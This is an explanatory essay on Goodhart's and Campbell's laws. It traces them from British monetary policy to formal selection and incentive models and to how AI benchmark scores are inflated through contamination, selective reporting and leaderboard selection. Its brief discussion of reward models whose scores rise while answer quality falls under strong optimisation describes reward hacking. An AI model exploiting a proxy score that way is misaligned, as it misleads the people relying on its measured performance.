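# When the measure replaces the thing measured, and what this means for claims about AI performance

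## Measures, targets and what an AI performance claim consists of

Organisations often use a number to judge what they cannot observe directly. Hospitals use waiting times, schools use test scores, and companies that sell AI use accuracy rates on standard tests. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law began as an aside about monetary policy, and people now apply it to policing, universities, medicine and machine learning.

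A construct is the thing one wants to know about, such as health, learning or skill at programming. A measure, or metric, is a number produced by a fixed procedure and used to represent a construct. It becomes a target when someone attaches rewards, penalties or reputation to it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so the number of questions (the measure) is a fair guide to learning (the construct). The teacher then announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students start asking questions just to raise their count, so the count no longer tracks learning, and the lesson suffers because pointless questions take up time.

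The teacher has lost an indicator and the class has lost part of a lesson. Goodhart wrote about the loss of the indicator, and the American social scientist Donald Campbell wrote about both losses.

### Goodhart and the money supply

In the late 1960s the Bank of England wanted to know whether the amount of money people and firms hold has a stable relation to incomes, prices and interest rates. If it does, a government can hope to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. The historian Duncan Needham tells the story in his chapter on British monetary targets in *The 1981 Budget*. In 1970 an internal Bank group, with Goodhart as the main author of its final report, concluded that the relation was stable enough to use. In 1971 the authorities scrapped their ceilings on bank lending and began using interest rates to control M3, a broad measure of money that counts cash and bank deposits,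 including those that earn interest. In March 1972 the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by 20 per cent to accommodate that year's Budget. Officials made this forecast an unpublished target, but M3 grew by 27 per cent that year. The next year they aimed for no more than 15 per cent, but it grew by 25 per cent.

Missing a target does not by itself demonstrate Goodhart's law, and some of the overshoot happened because the prime minister, Edward Heath, did not want higher interest rates. The failure of the equations is more interesting. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche fitted them to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict the next ten quarters. The M3 predictions were too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those by more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1,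 a narrower total of cash and deposits that customers can withdraw on demand, only two of the ten errors were that large.

Goodhart later explained what had gone wrong in *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014), a memoir of the episode. Before 1971 the big banks had an agreement that fixed the gap between what they charged on loans and what they paid on deposits. The gap was constant throughout the data, so no equation could have captured the effect of changing it. The reform ended the agreement, the banks began to compete for deposits, and the gap shrank. At times it turned negative, and a company could then profit by borrowing money merely to deposit it again. Each round added to M3 without anyone buying anything. Bankers and officials called this the merry-go-round. One of the new system's controls, a power to make banks place extra deposits with the Bank of England, made the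 problem worse by narrowing the gap further. Goodhart judged much of the growth in M3 to be "artificial".

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart (2018) described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. Goodhart had observed that many countries adopted money-supply targets, each choosing the monetary total with the best record, and that the relationships then broke down worst for the chosen totals. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some general loss of accuracy, but they less easily explain why the chosen totals did worst.

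This is limited evidence for a law. In Britain, at least, the regularity failed because the new policy changed the conditions under which it had held, not because of cheating. Only a handful of politicians and officials knew of the 20 per cent target, and the companies on the merry-go-round were trying to profit from an interest margin. This is close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so relations estimated under the old rules mislead. Goodhart thinks the law covers this and also the risk that the authority that sets a target will overlook manipulation because it wants to report success.

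Inflation passed 25 per cent in 1975, after the surge in M3, and many took this as proof that M3 had mattered all along. According to Needham's *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, senior officials concluded that nobody could control the British money supply tightly, while influential politicians and commentators concluded that only tighter control would cure inflation. The Thatcher government followed the second view in 1980. The M3 equations had undoubtedly failed, but Goodhart leaves open how much of the inflation came from money and how much from oil prices and wage indexation.

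### Campbell, Hoskin and Strathern

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011) sets out what Campbell called two pessimistic laws. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator in its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes" behind it. Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which sorts the law into several formal types, notes that Campbell arguably came first.

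Police work supplied an example of damage to both the measure and the work being measured. Some American departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the number unreliable. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, in a way that damaged justice. A burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and the researcher whose fieldwork Campbell drew on believed that many of these confessions were false.

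A school experiment in Texarkana more closely resembles the later problems with AI tests. Private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. They turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that test, and that they had achieved this. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the goal of teaching.

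Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and that some measures, such as the American census and the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to corruption. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote counts, although elections had far more safeguards. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs and money had long depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until recently. On his account, the more that depends on a measure, the more corrupted it should become, and this can be checked.

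Goodhart described a prediction that stops working, which can happen without anyone behaving badly, whereas Campbell described how people under pressure spoil both the number and the work. The blogger alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, quotes the view that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell, and that seems right.

The popular sentence came later, from other writers. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing on the history of accountability, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern produced the version now commonly quoted, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was following Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) points out. Her example was the upper-second-class degree: the more it becomes an expectation, the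 less it distinguishes one student from another. These versions drop Goodhart's "tend to" and extend his remark about statistical relations to every measure. Taken literally, that is too strong, as Campbell's census and price index suggest.

### How the number takes over

A measure can displace its construct by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

People being measured can manipulate the number, as the Texarkana contractors did, and the police who delayed their paperwork. They can do this without lying. Campbell mentions an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, though every placement they reported was real. Outside checks can catch some of this. Manheim also suggests keeping the metric secret, randomising it, or choosing it only after the work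 is done.

None of that helps when the person reading the number forgets what it stood for. This is called surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the construct, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. Psychologists and accounting researchers have studied it in experiments. The money-supply files may contain a mild case. In February 1971 Goodhart warned that the coming reform would make M3 misleading and argued for watching M1 instead. The first objection on the list, as Goodhart reproduces it, was that M3 was "currently hallowed as the 'official index'".

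People can also rebuild the whole activity around the number. A Soviet nail factory made its largest nails when planners set its goal by weight, and its smallest when they set it by the number of items. The figures could be accurate while the country was still short of the nails it needed. Strathern was describing this kind of change when she wrote that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

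Machine learning has also rebuilt itself around numbers, with some benefit. In the 1960s researchers promised the American defence research agency DARPA machine translation and object recognition within a few years, and did not deliver. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA responded in the late 1980s by making researchers compete on concrete problems with public data and judging them on examples they had not seen. Beating the best existing score has since become the main way to justify a new method. This replaced grand promises with checkable results, and work of this kind on predicting the shapes of proteins won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also means that careers and sales now depend on the scores, the condition Campbell warned about.

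### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a company announces, "Our model scores 90 per cent on a coding test, so it can do an engineer's work." This claim has five parts.

The model is the trained program. The harness is the software around the model during the test, which sets what tools the model can use, what it keeps in memory between steps and what instructions it receives. The same model can score differently in another harness, so the 90 per cent is a result for the model and harness together. The benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka list its components as a problem to solve, a dataset with a portion held back for evaluation, a metric and a public ranking. The last two parts of the claim are the score and the conclusion, which follows the word "so".

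The score is an average. For n tasks with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the measured error of a model f is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for each answer. If a failed task counts as 1 and a solved one as 0, a score of 90 per cent means R̂ = 0.1. What one would like to know is the expected error R(f), the average over all the tasks of this kind that the model might ever meet. The measured error is a good estimate of it under three conditions. The tasks must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from a single population of tasks. And there must be enough of them: with 500 tasks, chance alone leaves a margin of about two and a half points either side of 90, and with 100 tasks about six.

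Even if all three hold, the company has learned only how its model would do on more tasks from the same source. Concluding anything about an engineer's work takes further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M together with the assumptions A implies the inference I. In the coding example, A is implicit in the word "so". It includes the assumptions that the tasks adequately represent what engineers do (content validity), that the model would also do well on other reasonable tests of the same skill (external validity), and that a better score means better results where a customer uses the model (consequential validity).

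Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the construct. Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test, which requires that the attribute being measured cause the score. Others treat it as a property of the interpretation, so the same score can be valid evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the second view, which is more useful for judging advertisements because the test stays the same while the conclusions drawn from it vary a great deal.

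*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, advises policymakers to ask three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which cannot. A test of arithmetic may well settle the criterion claim "This model can serve as a calculator", but it provides little evidence about the construct claim "This model is intelligent". The brief's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions, which companies have used to support broad claims about reasoning. In the coding example, the company has evidence for the criterion claim "solves 90 per cent of these tasks in this harness", which is different from the claim "can do an engineer's work".

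Stanford HAI argues that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad would not by itself show expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes adaptability and judgement. A model may still have that wider ability, and other evidence may show it. Benchmarks have also been useful for comparing methods, since those that did better on ImageNet, a large test of image classification, tended to produce better models for other tasks too. Inferring wider ability from a score is harder with general-purpose models, whose developers test for broad skills without a particular use in mind.

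### Four steps from score to claim

A buyer has four questions to ask about a seller's figure, meaning a performance number from a company that profits if the product looks good.

1. Did the seller obtain the score as stated? This covers the model, the harness and the scoring, and also contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data.
2. Did the seller select it from others? A company may run several versions, several harnesses or several benchmarks and publish the best result. Each number can be genuine and the published one still flattering.
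3. Does the score measure the ability named?
4. Does that ability carry over to the buyer's use? A model can be good at programming in general and of little help with one firm's old code and unwritten habits.

Stanford HAI's questions mainly address the third and fourth steps. They start from a reported result, and a policymaker could work through all of them without learning that the result was the best of twenty. Selection is also easy to miss because the evidence of it is in the results the seller did not publish.

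The step at which a claim fails can depend on what the seller said. If the Texarkana contractors had told the schools that the pupils had never seen the test items, their figures would have failed at the first step. But the contractors said they had promised only a score on that test. The scores were acceptable on those terms, and the failure came when anyone took them as evidence that the children had learned more.

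## Why pressure on a measure weakens it: formal models

The Texarkana contractors raised scores by teaching the answers. But a score can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it, because someone selected the highest one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can make a measure diverge from its goal, the construct somebody wants more of: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The four often occur together, but some do much more damage than others, and some are much easier to correct.

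### Four mechanisms

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. Height helps, so the coach will do better than one who drafts at random, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best because skill and speed matter too. This is called the regressional effect. If a measure equals the goal plus some error, selecting for a high measure selects for a large error as well as a high goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

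The extremal effect appears when people learn a relation in the ordinary range and then rely on it far outside that range. Suppose the true value of some activity is x − x²/100, where x is the amount of it. For x between 0 and 5, a straight line fits well because the second term never exceeds 0.25. Someone who trusts that line and raises x as far as possible will pass the peak at x = 50, and by x = 100 the value is back to zero. Relations can also change abruptly. Some instruments read too low in winds stronger than they can handle, so readings near their limit accompany more damage than one would expect from the usual relation.

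Sometimes the person in charge breaks the relation between a measure and a goal by acting on it. A planner who covers a windy area with windmills may slow the wind that made the site attractive. A teacher who alters pupils' marks changes the measure but not their learning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, favouring length will produce longer answers that are no better. The failure of the British money-supply equations after the 1971 reform was also mostly of this kind.

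The adversarial effect requires someone else with their own aims. According to a common story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In a more ordinary example from Manheim, a college admits students by their school grades, and some applicants have high grades because they took easy classes. The college therefore admits some of the wrong people even before anyone reacts to its rule, which is the regressional effect again. Once applicants learn the rule, they have a reason to take easy classes on purpose.

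*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional effect as the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows how the errors behave can correct for them with Bayes' rule. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden, with little warning in the ordinary range.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants. Each score M is the applicant's quality G plus an error X. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Among applicants who score m, the average quality is

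E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = m/2.

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to any particular high score.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41, so the employer can expect a winning score near 3.55. The winner's expected quality is half that, about 1.77, and the rest is luck. If the winner took a second test with fresh errors, the expected score would be 1.77. Testing more applicants gives these averages:

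| Applicants tested | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best applicant present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A wider search increases the gap between the winner's score and the winner's quality, but it also finds better people, and the employer has no reason to hire someone with a lower score. The relation between score and quality hasn't changed either, which is a reason to hesitate before calling this Goodhart's law. The employer goes wrong only by reading a score of 3.55 as a quality of 3.55, and one who knows the two variances can correct this by dividing the score by two. The same arithmetic applies to a seller who runs many tests and publishes the best result.

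The score does become worse at ranking the top scorers. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all applicants, but only about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent of scorers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the term "benign" for cases like this, where the score gradually stops distinguishing between the top scorers while their quality keeps rising.

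Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected quality of those who score above a high bar m is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They proved this for cases where quality varies more than error does, and it can fail otherwise. If quality has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the errors tend to favor weaker applicants. The fraction is then −1/4, so applicants with higher scores are worse on average.

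### Rare, enormous errors

Very large errors almost never happen under a normal distribution. But many real quantities, such as stock-market returns, have heavy tails, which means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A power law is the standard example. In the one used below, doubling the size of an error cuts its probability to an eighth.

If an employer considers only scores of 10 or more, an applicant of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, and an applicant of quality 2 needs an error of at least 8. With normal errors of variance 1, the stronger applicant is about 80 million times as likely to qualify. With power-law errors, the ratio is (10/8)³, or about two, and if the employer raises the minimum score to 100, the stronger applicant is only about 6 per cent more likely to qualify. So when errors follow a power law, past some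 point a higher score is evidence of a larger error and says almost nothing about quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. Suppose that quality and error are independent, the error has a heavy tail, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the bar rises, the expected quality of the applicants above it returns to the average for all applicants. If instead the tail of the error falls off faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises indefinitely.

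The type of error also affects how quality changes as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied cases in which quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, stricter selection raises quality up to a point and then has no further effect. With power-law errors, quality rises and then drops steeply back to where it started. During the drop, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

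Among candidates who clear the bar, quality and score are negatively correlated, even though quality adds to the score. This is because a weaker candidate needs a larger error to clear the bar, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. With the power law above, errors of at least x average 1.5x. If the bar is 10, a candidate of quality 0 who clears it has an average score of 15. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such errors average 13.5, so the average score is 14.5.

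El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be harmful. For a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, this threshold is about half the candidates. For 0.99 it is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

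These alarming figures depend heavily on the assumption that quality has a fixed maximum. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave quality a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, harm began only at about the top one in four million, rather than near the top one in 256 as the rule of thumb would suggest. When quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers approaches 1, so harder selection makes the measure better. If a few candidates are a hundred times better than the rest, an enormous score probably belongs to one of them.

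So it matters which tail is heavier, but this is hard to find out because people usually observe only the score. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which are programs trained on people's ratings to score a language model's answers. They ran one on 16,000 texts from a language model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores, but found only modest ones. They tested only two reward models and could not search every possible text, but the results would be reassuring if the errors were also independent of quality.

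They probably are not independent. Experiments on reward models have found that quality can fall under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality is the reason. They give a small example of how it could matter. Quality is normal with variance 1. Candidates within one unit of the average get scores with a normal error of variance 4, and everyone else gets a perfectly accurate score. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. Yet almost everyone who clears a very high bar will be from the middling group, because only they can get lucky. Their expected quality therefore never gets past 1, however high the bar. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1. The point survives.)

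The outcome is worse if errors vary most among the weakest candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed such a case, in which expected quality falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system, which is closer to a real product. Its designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what they have been watching. Across the system's settings, the designers' estimate of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. Out of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest estimate, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of 986. Another setting would have achieved an actual satisfaction of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, which is fair, since they chose the size of the designers' mistake themselves.

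### Paying for part of a job

So far the candidates have only waited to be chosen. Once their pay depends on the measure, they have a reason to change how they work. Economists treat this as a problem between a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, sought to explain why a great many employees earn a fixed wage, when standard theory says employers should reward whatever they can measure and hold back only because workers dislike risky pay. They argue that most jobs have several parts, and that rewarding one part draws attention from the others. They cite the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, in which supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

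In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost C, and the effort produces a benefit B for the principal. The principal sees only a noisy signal of the effort and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of the signal. With one task, the best rate is

α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²),

where B′ is the benefit of a little more effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the signal and C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. Noise makes the best reward smaller but does not eliminate it.

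Now add a second useful task that nobody can measure. The best rate for the measured task becomes

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The important change is in the numerator, where C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. The principal must then subtract the damage to the unmeasured task from the benefit of the measured one. The best reward for the measured task can therefore be zero or negative, even when its measure is perfectly accurate. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is larger than it would otherwise be. The dispute over teachers' pay therefore depends partly on the factual question of whether teaching basic skills makes it easier or harder to teach pupils to think.

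Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case of this, using home renovation as the example. The homeowner can measure whether the work is finished on time but not how carefully it is done. The contractor can move hours freely between speed and care, and is content to work a certain number of hours without any bonus. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer speed to care and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts every hour into speed. A renovation done without care is worthless, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

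Real contractors have pride and reputations, and a small bonus would not wipe out all their care. The theorem is still a useful guide to where bonuses should be rare. Penalties or rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, and surprisingly uncommon in home renovation. (Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a duller explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing the plans.)

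Fast-food chains are a better comparison because they run nearly identical restaurants under two arrangements. Franchisees own their outlets and pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. This fits the model because a manager on commission could raise this year's sales by neglecting the long-term value of an outlet that belongs to someone else, whereas a franchisee would bear the loss. This pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because franchisees may differ from managers in other ways.

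### Distortion in numbers

A measure can also be free of noise and still reward the wrong things. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their risk, which comes from noise, and their distortion, which comes from a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise the true value. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews models that leave risk aside and focus on this mismatch, under the heading of "get what you pay for" problems.

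Consider a support worker who can put effort e₁ into solving customers' problems and effort e₂ into splitting problems into several tickets. The employer counts closed tickets, and the count is e₁ + 2e₂. The true value is e₁ alone. Effort costs the worker (e₁² + e₂²)/2, and the employer pays b for each unit of the count. The worker therefore chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise

b(e₁ + 2e₂) − (e₁² + e₂²)/2.

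The solution is e₁ = b and e₂ = 2b. Compared with no bonus and no effort, the count rises by b + 4b = 5b and the true value rises by b. One fifth of the increase in the count comes from solving more of customers' problems, and the other four fifths adds no true value.

The employer has to compensate the worker for all that effort, including the useless part. The total cost of effort is 2.5b², so the net gain is b − 2.5b². It peaks at 0.1 when b = 0.2 and turns negative above b = 0.4. If the measure counted only solved problems, the employer could set b = 1 and get a net gain of 0.5, five times the most the distorted measure can deliver. With the distorted measure, setting b = 1 would raise the count by 5 and the true value by 1, but the effort would cost 2.5, leaving a net loss of 1.5.

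The true value rises here because each activity has its own cost, so splitting tickets does not make solving problems harder. Suppose instead that the worker divides one stock of effort between the two, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, with a cost of (e₁ + e₂)²/2. An hour of splitting raises the count twice as much as an hour of solving, so the worker only splits tickets. The count rises by 4b, but the true value does not rise. If the worker had been solving some problems out of conscientiousness before the bonus, they would stop, and the true value would fall. An employer who looked only at the count would see much the same improvement whether the costs were separate or shared.

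The same thing can happen if splitting harms customers. With the original costs, the gain from e₁ disappears if each unit of splitting does half a unit of damage, and becomes a loss if it does more. A company that tunes an AI model to a benchmark is in a similar position to the support worker. Some of the tuning may improve the model and some may improve only the score, and the size of the score increase does not show how much of the tuning did each.

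*Misaligned Agents* (2026) extends this line of work to managers who decide how to divide a firm's resources. The best contract puts more weight on whatever the firm measures well, so the manager gives too many resources to it. Raising the reward for the poorly measured part would only lead to more gaming. The paper proposes choosing the manager with this bias in mind, since the contract alone cannot remove it.

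### When a target still works

In these models, everyone remembers what the measure stands for. The support worker's employer knows that the goal is to solve problems, and sets the bonus with the distortion in mind. Real managers may forget the goal, so surrogation could do damage that these models leave out. The employer in the models also knows how large the errors are and how hard each activity is for the worker, but few real employers know either.

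The theorems about tails should be applied to real tests with caution, because they assume a threshold that rises without limit. A test with a maximum score of 100 cannot overstate anyone by more than 100 points. Kwa and colleagues point out that a quantity with a finite set of possible values cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, though it may behave as if it did over the range that matters. Contamination could make the errors on an AI benchmark behave this way by giving a few models much larger errors than the rest.

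A measure stays useful for choosing between candidates if quality varies more than error does, and if large errors are rare and no more likely for weak candidates than for strong ones. More testing can help meet these conditions. If the employer with 100 applicants averaged two tests with independent errors, the winner's expected score would drop from 3.55 to 3.07, but the winner's expected quality would rise from 1.77 to 2.05. This works only if the errors are independent, so ten tests that all reward the same trick are little better than one.

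For incentives, the main condition is that the easiest way to raise the measure should also advance the goal. Manheim suggests imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it, which is an easy way to look for cases where this condition fails. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks the employer can measure and another does the rest. The employer can then offer the first a strong bonus and the second a fixed wage, and the bonus no longer pulls anyone away from the unmeasured work. This requires tasks that can be separated, and a teacher can hardly leave it to a colleague to teach students to think.

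An employer can also measure the distortion and subtract it. In the support worker's case, deducting two units from the count for each unit of ticket-splitting would leave e₁. But an employer who could observe ticket-splitting that well could forbid it instead.

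## What a seller chooses to report: formal models

A buyer usually sees only the results that a seller chose to publish, whereas an employer who tests 100 applicants sees every score. Published results can mislead even when they are all true. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. The calculations may be correct, but the salesman chose which chart to show. This problem arises at selection, one of the four steps from score to claim.

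### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose a third of sellers have a product that answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, a third have one that is right 75 per cent of the time, and a third have one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each seller knows its product's accuracy and can prove it for free. Sellers may keep quiet but may not lie, and buyers pay one dollar for each percentage point of accuracy they expect.

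If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average and pay $75. A seller at 90 can get $90 by publishing, and so publishes. Buyers then know that a silent seller is at 60 or 75, and they pay $67.50. Now the sellers at 75 do better by publishing too. Only the sellers at 60 remain silent, so buyers pay a silent seller $60, which is what the product is worth. Economists call this unravelling.

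*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that vague claims unravel as well. If a seller states that a box holds at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so the result requires neither competition nor reputation, but it does require claims that someone can check. For example, a doctor cannot prove that they are the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because nobody has defined "best".

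Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data. As he pointed out, the result assumes that the buyer can verify each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few sellers can prove.

### Why sellers still keep quiet

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not harm their firms in the marketplace if disclosed. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Suppose half the sellers never tested their products. A seller who tested and got 60 can now stay silent, and buyers cannot tell that seller from the untested ones. Out of every four silent sellers, three are untested, with an average of 75, and one is at 60, so buyers pay $71.25. The seller at 60 gains $11.25 by staying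 silent, all of it from the three untested sellers, who each lose $3.75.

If an AI company publishes no score on a benchmark, it may never have run the benchmark, or it may have run it and done badly. The missing score is more suspicious if the benchmark is well known and cheap to run, because almost any company would have tried it.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a seller who runs one test in public and may then run more in private. If buyers know that the seller can run at most three more, the seller can prove it has hidden no results by publishing three more, even useless ones. If buyers are unsure of the limit, the seller can't prove this, and their suspicion can cost it money. So sellers, too, may benefit from a public register of tests.

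The cost of publishing also stops the unravelling. Suppose buyers believe only an outside auditor, who charges $10. Sellers at 90 still publish and keep $80. Sellers at 75 would keep only $65 if they published, so they stay silent with the sellers at 60 and get $67.50. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe this as the general pattern, with only sellers above some threshold publishing. Forcing everyone to publish can backfire if testing is expensive. A drug company that had to disclose everything it learned about side effects might study them less.

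Finally, buyers may not be sceptical enough. If half of them assume a silent seller is average and pay $75, and the other half assume the worst and pay $60, a seller at 60 collects $67.50 on average by staying silent. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average, and laboratory experiments have also found that people are too trusting when information is withheld.

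### The best of k equal variants

Suppose a company has k variants of a model, all equally good, each of which would solve 90 per cent of an endless supply of similar tasks. The company runs each variant on 500 tasks and publishes the highest score. The standard error of one score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the published score will exceed 90 by these amounts on average:

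| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.4 |

With ten variants, the company will typically publish a score of about 92. Printing a margin of error beside it does not correct for picking the best score, because the usual margin assumes that the company chose the variant before the test. A single score lands above the 95 per cent margin around the true score 2.5 per cent of the time, but the best of ten does so 22 per cent of the time. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias when researchers tuned 11 downloadable models and reported the winning score. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten private variants added about 100 points to a company's best rating on a public leaderboard.

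The table overstates the problem for variants that take the same test. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which re-examines a comparison of automated machine learning tools, explains why. If the 500 tasks happen to be easy, every variant's score rises, and picking the highest gains nothing from this shared luck. If the variants' results have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the best of ten variants scores only about one point too high.

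Readers of a public leaderboard make the selection themselves by looking at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the leader's score on 14 benchmarks. They drew random samples of the tasks, found the winner in each sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated an excess of 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2 per cent, and the correction lowered both to 78.3.

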